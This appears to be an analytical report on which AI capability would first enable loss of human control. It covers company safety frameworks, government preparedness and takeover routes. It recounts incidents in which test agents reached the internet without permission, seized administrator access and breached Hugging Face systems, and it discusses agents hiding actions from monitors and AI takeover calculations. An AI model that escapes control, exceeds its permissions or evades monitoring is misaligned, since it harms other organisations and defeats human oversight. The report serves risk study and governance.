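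In the Hugging Face case, people noticed parts of the problem several times without agreeing on what they meant. OpenAI recounts that around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator access to the package server, took it offline and made repairs. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand why the agents' message board mattered.

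Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, when agents attacking its own systems in a separate episode set off an alert. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had left behind, a partly lucky discovery that connected the two companies' investigations of the same attack.

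OpenAI also had trouble removing the agents' work and finding every copy of the model. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to become administrators again. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the main model family, then found another version six days later. All this happened on equipment that OpenAI controlled, and finding copies on other people's machines would presumably be harder.

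However, people learned from these failures. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, whereas 83 days passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. This is one case, and a quick warning is not the same as a quick response, but it shows that a bad response time can improve greatly within months.

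None of these agents made a sustained attempt to take power. They pursued data or better scores and did not resist losing what they had taken. A real takeover attempt might provoke a faster response because the stakes would be obvious, or a slower one because the AI would be hiding and interfering with the investigation. The sample is also biased because it can include only incidents that somebody discovered. The response times are therefore better evidence of ordinary organisational delays, such as nobody checking an inbox, than of how a struggle for control would end.

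### Pauses and voluntary promises

On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model involved in the intrusion. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, the company suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found new ways to escape, which the company says it repaired. They did not find an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

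A leading developer can therefore stop when it recognises a problem, even under heavy commercial pressure. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed, and it announced the restart three weeks afterwards. Outside evaluators at METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

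Pausing may also get harder as AI does more of the work. The September pause covered both the training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. If AI systems did most of a company's research, such a pause would stop most of that research, including work on safety and on finding the fault.

Political responses have so far relied on companies' consent. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, and in September Amodei called for companies to pace it voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes two proposals in the US Congress that would go further. One would require developers to keep the technical ability to turn their models off and would let the government order a shutdown. The other would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety limits. President Trump rejected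 new restrictions.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for the first board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

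If companies carry out the accord, it should help people notice problems, because people outside the development teams would check whether the monitoring works. It does less to help them act, because the company that profits from a model keeps the power to stop it, and the accord covers only the companies that signed.

### How much governments would have to improvise

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities that governments might need to respond to an AI crisis, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. They also wrote fewer than 30 crisis scenarios of four kinds. For each pairing of capability and scenario they rated, they asked whether the crisis would call for the capability, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could put it together in the time available.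 They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities.

They judged that governments could not generally improvise 12 of those 13. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise differed by type of crisis:

| Type of crisis | Gap |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber | 36% |

Governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity teams, which would help somewhat in the last two. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so one that had most of them might still fail.

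These numbers are rough. Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and do not hold strongly to the results. They chose the more severe scenario when several fitted, and assumed that supporting capabilities were missing. Both choices may make governments look less prepared. But they also assumed a generally competent government, which may be generous given the unread Medicare email. The lower cyber gap is only partly reassuring, because if an AI hacked its way out of its developer's systems, existing security teams might deal with the break-ins without being able to find or stop the AI behind them.

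The pilot also suggests preparing to contain AI systems already in use, which could change the course of the crisis in 32% of scenarios. Getting institutions to work together helped in most scenarios but could change the course of the crisis in only 4%. Containment requires legal powers, technical access and practice, all of which take time to arrange. New reporting laws in Europe and the United States do not supply them, and a report is useful only if the authority that receives it can act. Some laws may not even require a report. *The Next Web*'s "OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach" notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July breach.

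Governments would also have to agree on when to use such powers. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based on signs such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The July agents were in a controlled test but broke into another company's live systems, so officials could reasonably disagree about the level, and it would be better to discuss that before a crisis.

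A government that prepared only for the AI capability experts ranked first could make the same kind of mistake Britain made in preparing for pandemics. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the country's preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms.

### Which candidate each kind of resistance weakens most

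Resistance could change the ranking a great deal. If people are poor at all four steps, a misaligned AI might need only research ability and enough hacking skill to defeat its developer's monitoring. If people are good at all four, the AI would probably have to survive a united attempt to shut it down, which makes robots and self-sufficiency much more likely to be the last missing capability. Improving one step at a time would affect some candidates more than others.

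Better detection would reduce the risk from automated AI research more than the risk from other capabilities, at least where the danger is that a misaligned system sabotages its successors. Such a system runs on its developer's computers, so a developer that caught it early could stop it without a fight. Detection would help less with the speed of automated research, because companies already publicize it.

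Better agreement about the facts would weaken persuasion more than any other capability. A persuasive AI benefits from convincing people that nothing is wrong, or from keeping them divided until it is too late. It would find this much harder if decision-makers could check its claims against physical inspections, records it cannot alter and advice from separately trained AI systems. Trusted ways for leaders to communicate would also help, as King Juan Carlos's televised address did during Spain's attempted coup in 1981.

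Restricting an AI's means to act would weaken weapons design more than the other capabilities. Making and using a new weapon requires laboratories, suppliers and a method of delivery, and authorities can guard or inspect each of them. Air filters, protective equipment and stockpiled medicines also save lives even when nobody knows who released a disease. These measures would be less useful against an AI that took command of an army's existing weapons.

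Speed matters most against hacking, because an intruder can act within hours while an organisation spends days discussing what to do. Telling a victim within 48 hours is much better than after 83 days, but 48 hours is still almost four times as long as the July agents took to gain administrative control. Automatic isolation of machines, tested backups, and staff with standing permission to disconnect a system would therefore help more against hacking than against any slower route.

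People would probably have years to respond to robotics with self-sufficiency, and they would almost certainly notice the factories. But they would struggle to agree to give up a profitable technology while it still seemed harmless. A strike would achieve less the longer they took to agree.

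## Why do researchers rank the candidates differently?

Most rankings of the five candidates depend on assumptions about how well people would resist and which route AI would take. For example, researchers who expect an open conflict have to consider whether robots could keep the power stations running, but this matters little to those who expect an AI to hide inside its developer's computers.

### Who puts which capability first

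Few researchers have tried to rank all five candidates, so the table gives the ability that matters most in each argument, along with its assumptions about the route to loss of control and the resistance to it.

| Author | Most important ability | Assumed route | Assumed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI research | A system improves itself, prepares in secret, then acts | People do not notice, because it pretends to be friendly |
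| Chan and colleagues | AI research | Automated research quickly produces other dangerous abilities | Safeguards and laws improve too slowly |
| Amodei | Hacking | A swarm of agents takes over the internet with a botnet | People cannot remove the botnet, for reasons he does not explain |
| *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Persuasion | An AI guides a human leader who takes over a country | Rivals do not react in time to new ways of gaining influence |
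| Yudkowsky's earlier argument | Technology research, including weapons | Molecular machines kill people and replace their labour | Nobody recognises the danger until the machines are ready |
| AI Impacts | Self-sufficiency | An AI defeats humanity and then has to maintain itself | People would notice an AI taking over chip factories |
| Christiano | No single one | Useful AI systems spread everywhere, then many fail at once | People cannot recover from the crisis |
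| Kulveit and colleagues | Doing ordinary work cheaply | People gradually lose their economic and political influence | People resist, but competition and lobbying defeat them |
| Barak and Edelman | None would be enough | A long contest of strategy | Strong, because people have AI systems of their own |

Some of these positions are compatible. For instance, Bostrom and AI Impacts use "first" in different senses and mostly describe the beginning and the end of the same long route to loss of control.

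Other disagreements are real, such as whether an AI could take over while it still relied on human workers.

Rankings also depend on when they were written. In 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, no AI system could do research or break into a company. Amodei wrote two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is not surprising that his most urgent example was hacking. Incidents draw attention to abilities that AI already has, rather than to the last one it would need before humans could lose control.

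### What AI companies watch for

Companies disagree about which capabilities need a threshold in their safety policies, and persuasion is the clearest example.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered persuasion as well as cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model would reach the top level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

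OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would handle persuasion through measures such as rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

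Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm.

The two companies' positions on manipulation have since become more similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about complying with European and Californian law, covers manipulation again but has no capability levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a capability level for manipulation but describes it as exploratory. Neither company has a settled way to measure when persuasion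 becomes dangerous.

A rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July. GovAI's analysis of the rewrite, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by AI, and automated research. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that a model crosses the research threshold if it doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, which matters because Anthropic staff have reported a fourfold gain while overall AI progress has remained fairly steady.

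| Capability | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic, as described by GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Tracked | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Hacking | Tracked | One threshold | None |
| Persuasion | Covered, without levels | One exploratory threshold | None |
| Weapons | Biological and chemical tracked | One threshold and a lower warning level | Chemical and biological thresholds |
| Self-sufficiency | None, but autonomous replication is under study | None | None |
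| Evading oversight | Exploratory levels | A warning level | A threshold for sabotage |

All three companies watch for automated AI research and for weapons. But it can be hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective.

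OpenAI may also change its list. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

### Why company lists are not takeover rankings

These lists also cover misuse by people, so they do not simply rank the risk of takeover.

Google treats misuse and misalignment as separate dangers. Its thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation all concern people who misuse a model, while its levels for misaligned AI cover automated research and the combination of stealth and situational awareness that might let a model undermine human control. If we count only the misalignment levels, Google ranks AI research first among the five candidates.

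According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. The companies therefore seem to have different routes to loss of control in mind, since Google's rules fit a system that makes AI research too fast to control and OpenAI's fit one that breaks out.

Google also recommends how well the whole industry should protect each kind of model from theft. It uses a scale developed by RAND, on which higher levels keep out more capable attackers:

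- **Level 4** for a model that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. Whoever had it could soon reach much more powerful capabilities, and there might be no effective defence.
- **Level 3** for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress.
- **Level 2+** for hacking, because automated defence and changes in society would limit the damage.
- **Level 2+** for manipulation, because the harm develops more slowly and social defences can work.
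- **Level 2+** for weapons. Defences are hard to build, but the groups that would benefit most are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

Google's levels come close to ranking the candidates, and they depend heavily on assumptions about how much resistance an AI would meet. If automated cyber-defence turned out to be slow or unreliable, Google would have less reason to place hacking two levels below automated research.

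The reasoning about weapons also applies only to misuse. A misaligned AI is the model itself, so it does not have to steal the model. Without the need for theft, the difficulty of defending against biological weapons would be a reason to rank weapons design higher.

### How selection rules shape the lists

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what existing technology already allows, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion doesn't fit the last condition well, because opinions usually change slowly and other people can argue back. Criteria like these give capabilities that could cause a sudden disaster priority over those that could gradually weaken people's ability to respond.

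Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 changes divided safety experts. Some praised the clearer categories and greater attention to autonomous replication. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought replication still ranked too low, because OpenAI was studying it but did not yet track it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he called it a doomed strategy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". He also objected to dropping persuasion.

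His criticism is partly justified because the routes to loss of control that people can describe in detail are probably not the only ones. But a company has to test for something specific, and a vague threshold gives it little guidance about when to stop. The July attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. Hacking was already on OpenAI's list, but the company did not foresee that hundreds of agents would coordinate through a message board.

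None of the three companies has a threshold for self-sufficiency. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) suggests a likely reason. He proposed six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger costly safeguards, covering weapons, persuasion, hacking and automated AI research. To keep the list short, he mostly considered abilities that some humans already have and that AI might gain fairly soon. He also imagined the AI as a remote worker, who can write code and talk to people but cannot do physical work.

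Such a list excludes any capability that depends on robots, even if a takeover would require it. This makes sense for a company deciding what to test next. But it also means that when company policies omit self-sufficiency, that isn't evidence that AI could take over without it.

Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. His own criteria included a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. OpenAI's governance framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Stix and colleagues would classify a $1 billion loss as only a deviation. A company may therefore track a capability even if society would recover from any disaster it could cause.

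The EU's Code of Practice lists four systemic risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Because the Code lists loss of control alongside three risks that might help cause it, the list cannot show which of the three would come first. The Code does not list automated AI research separately, and OpenAI covers self-improvement under loss of control.

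OpenAI's top level for loss of control describes a model that outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect it escaping control. Expert-level work would presumably include AI research and hacking, but the level depends at least as much on planning and stealth, which every route to loss of control requires.

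### Matching capabilities to routes

TakeOverBench, a website created by the campaign groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, starts from four takeover scenarios and matches each one to capabilities from the list by Shevlane and colleagues.

| Scenario | Capabilities needed |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-term planning, hacking, self-proliferation and three others |
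| Persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-term planning, hacking, self-proliferation and two others |
| Self-improvement | AI development |
| Collusion between AI systems in powerful positions | Situational awareness, long-term planning and political strategy |

Hacking appears in only two of the four scenarios, so on this view not every route to loss of control requires it. In the collusion scenario, people have already given the AI systems important positions, which may be why the systems do not need to break in.

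TakeOverBench lists what AI would need to overpower people in every scenario except self-improvement, where it lists only what AI would need to begin, on the assumption that the other abilities will follow. Self-improvement therefore has only one requirement, which makes it look like the easiest scenario. If its requirements also included hacking, persuasion or robotics, it would look much more like the rest.

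Any claim that one capability arrived before another also depends on the level of performance required for each. TakeOverBench originally scored a model at 100% on one measure if it could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In January 2026, its developers raised the standard to 40 hours, so a model that had just reached 100% would fall to 20% without having changed.

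### What surveys of researchers show

No one seems to have asked researchers in a large survey which of the five capabilities would first make loss of control possible. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance on a related question, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that various scenarios had caused it. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligent system, takeover by many influence-seeking systems, war and deliberate misuse.

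The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most had little confidence in their own answers. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it took place before ChatGPT. It asked about scenarios, so two people who chose superintelligence might have had different capabilities in mind. Its definition of a catastrophe also covered any that humanity could have avoided by making different decisions about AI, including using more of it.

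Newer surveys do not fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not compare dangerous capabilities with one another, and Levy and colleagues asked only about persuasion.

The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safer AI, are making a more systematic comparison of published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their project, *Solving the Right Problem*, aims to catalogue these accounts, find gaps and disagreements, and work towards a consensus. It is still at an early stage. The reviewers have not fully assessed their list of candidate documents, and they are asking experts to suggest others.

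The review might show which routes most researchers take seriously. To say which would open first, they would also have to agree on when each capability will arrive.

### How assumptions produce a ranking

Since each route opens when the last capability it needs arrives, a simple formula gives t*, the earliest date at which loss of control is possible:

t* = min over routes (max over the capabilities in each route (arrival date))

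Suppose that hacking becomes good enough in year 1, automated AI research in year 2, persuasion in year 4 and self-sufficiency in year 8. These dates are invented and are not forecasts. Suppose also that there are only two routes:

- Route A needs hacking and self-sufficiency, so it opens in year 8.
- Route B needs hacking and persuasion, so it opens in year 4.

Loss of control becomes possible in year 4, when AI gains persuasion, the last capability route B requires. Both routes also require hacking, but delaying it from year 1 to year 3 would not change that date, because route B would still lack persuasion until year 4.

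Now suppose that in year 2, automated AI research cuts every remaining wait to a quarter of its length. Persuasion, which was two years away, arrives after half a year, in year 2.5. Self-sufficiency, which was six years away, arrives after a year and a half, in year 3.5. AI research is not part of either route, but it has brought t* forward by a year and a half.

Finally, suppose people get much better at resisting persuasion, so that without faster research AI would not become persuasive enough until year 10. With faster research, it would become persuasive enough in year 4, because the eight-year wait would shrink to a quarter of its length, or two years.

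| Assumptions | Route A opens | Route B opens | Last missing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | Year 8 | Year 4 | Persuasion |
| Faster research | Year 3.5 | Year 2.5 | Persuasion |
| Better resistance | Year 8 | Year 10 | Self-sufficiency |
| Faster research and better resistance | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Self-sufficiency |

Better resistance to persuasion makes route A the first to open, with or without faster research. It delays t* by four years on the original dates, from year 4 to year 8, but by only one year if research accelerates, from year 2.5 to year 3.5. Even stronger resistance would not delay t* further in either case, because route A would already be open.

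In this example, faster research cannot change the order of the routes because it shortens every wait by the same proportion. Real acceleration would probably be less even, because robots need factories and materials. If faster research only halves the wait for self-sufficiency, and people resist persuasion better, route A would open in year 5 and route B in year 4, and persuasion would again be the last missing capability. People who agree about everything else can therefore rank the capabilities differently because they disagree about how much automated research would speed up physical work.

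Adding a short route, in which AI systems could corrupt their successors using research ability alone, would matter even more. With this route, which appears in the access argument for automated AI research, loss of control would become possible in year 2 in all four cases. Much of the disagreement about AI research is about whether such a route exists.

The model treats each capability as either present or absent, but an AI might be able to deceive a careless company years before a careful one. How skilled the AI must be at hacking or persuasion therefore depends on the target, and better security can raise the level required.

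The model also uses exact dates instead of probabilities. Suppose each of two routes has a 30% chance of being open by year 5. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 51%. But both routes in the example need hacking. If the only uncertainty were whether hacking would be good enough, the routes would open together or not at all, and the chance would still be 30%. Treating routes that share a difficult step as independent makes loss of control look more likely than it is.

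Finally, capabilities affect one another, which a fixed list of dates cannot represent. A persuasive AI might talk someone into giving it a password and so need less skill at hacking. A major cyberattack might frighten governments into restricting AI, which would delay every other capability.

### If takeover is difficult

The formula gives the date when a takeover becomes possible, but an AI might not attempt one then. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic argument for the risk of AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways.

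If this assumption is right, the order of the candidates hardly matters for prevention, because an AI that could not use one route would take another. Training it never to lie or kill might not help, since it could find a plan that technically followed the rules. It could also ignore the consequences of failure because it would almost certainly succeed.

Carlsmith points out that the decision becomes much more complicated if success is uncertain. The AI would have to compare its best takeover plan with the best it could do without one. Suppose, for example, that it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and cooperation with people at 60. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation were worth 90 to it, the chance would have to be above 90%.

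One of Bostrom's examples shows how much an AI's reason to take over can depend on takeover being easy. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Taking over makes sense for this AI only if it involves almost no effort or risk. Even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip could outweigh the benefit of checking again.

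When takeover is difficult, the route matters. If an AI can succeed only by lying to its developers, training that makes it reluctant to lie could be enough to stop it. The July attack is a reason for caution, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company although nobody wanted them to. Still, developers would have a better chance of blocking one route than every route a far more capable system might find.

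The state of the world after a takeover also matters. A plague or a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and factories an AI depends on, whereas persuasion could leave them intact. An AI that had access to a devastating weapon might therefore prefer to wait until it was persuasive enough to take over peacefully. If several AI systems with different goals had to cooperate, they would also have to share the gains, which would make the attempt less attractive.

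One reply is that the systems to worry about are the extremely capable ones that will eventually arrive. Carlsmith thinks the weaker systems that come before them still matter a great deal, partly because they could help with alignment research and computer security. They also matter for the order of the candidates, because AI will be only just capable enough to use the first route when it opens, so a takeover then would probably be difficult and risky.

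Automated AI research could shorten this period. With the original invented dates, the second route opens four years after the first. If research accelerates, it opens only one year after the first, so people would have much less time in which blocking a single route could prevent a takeover.
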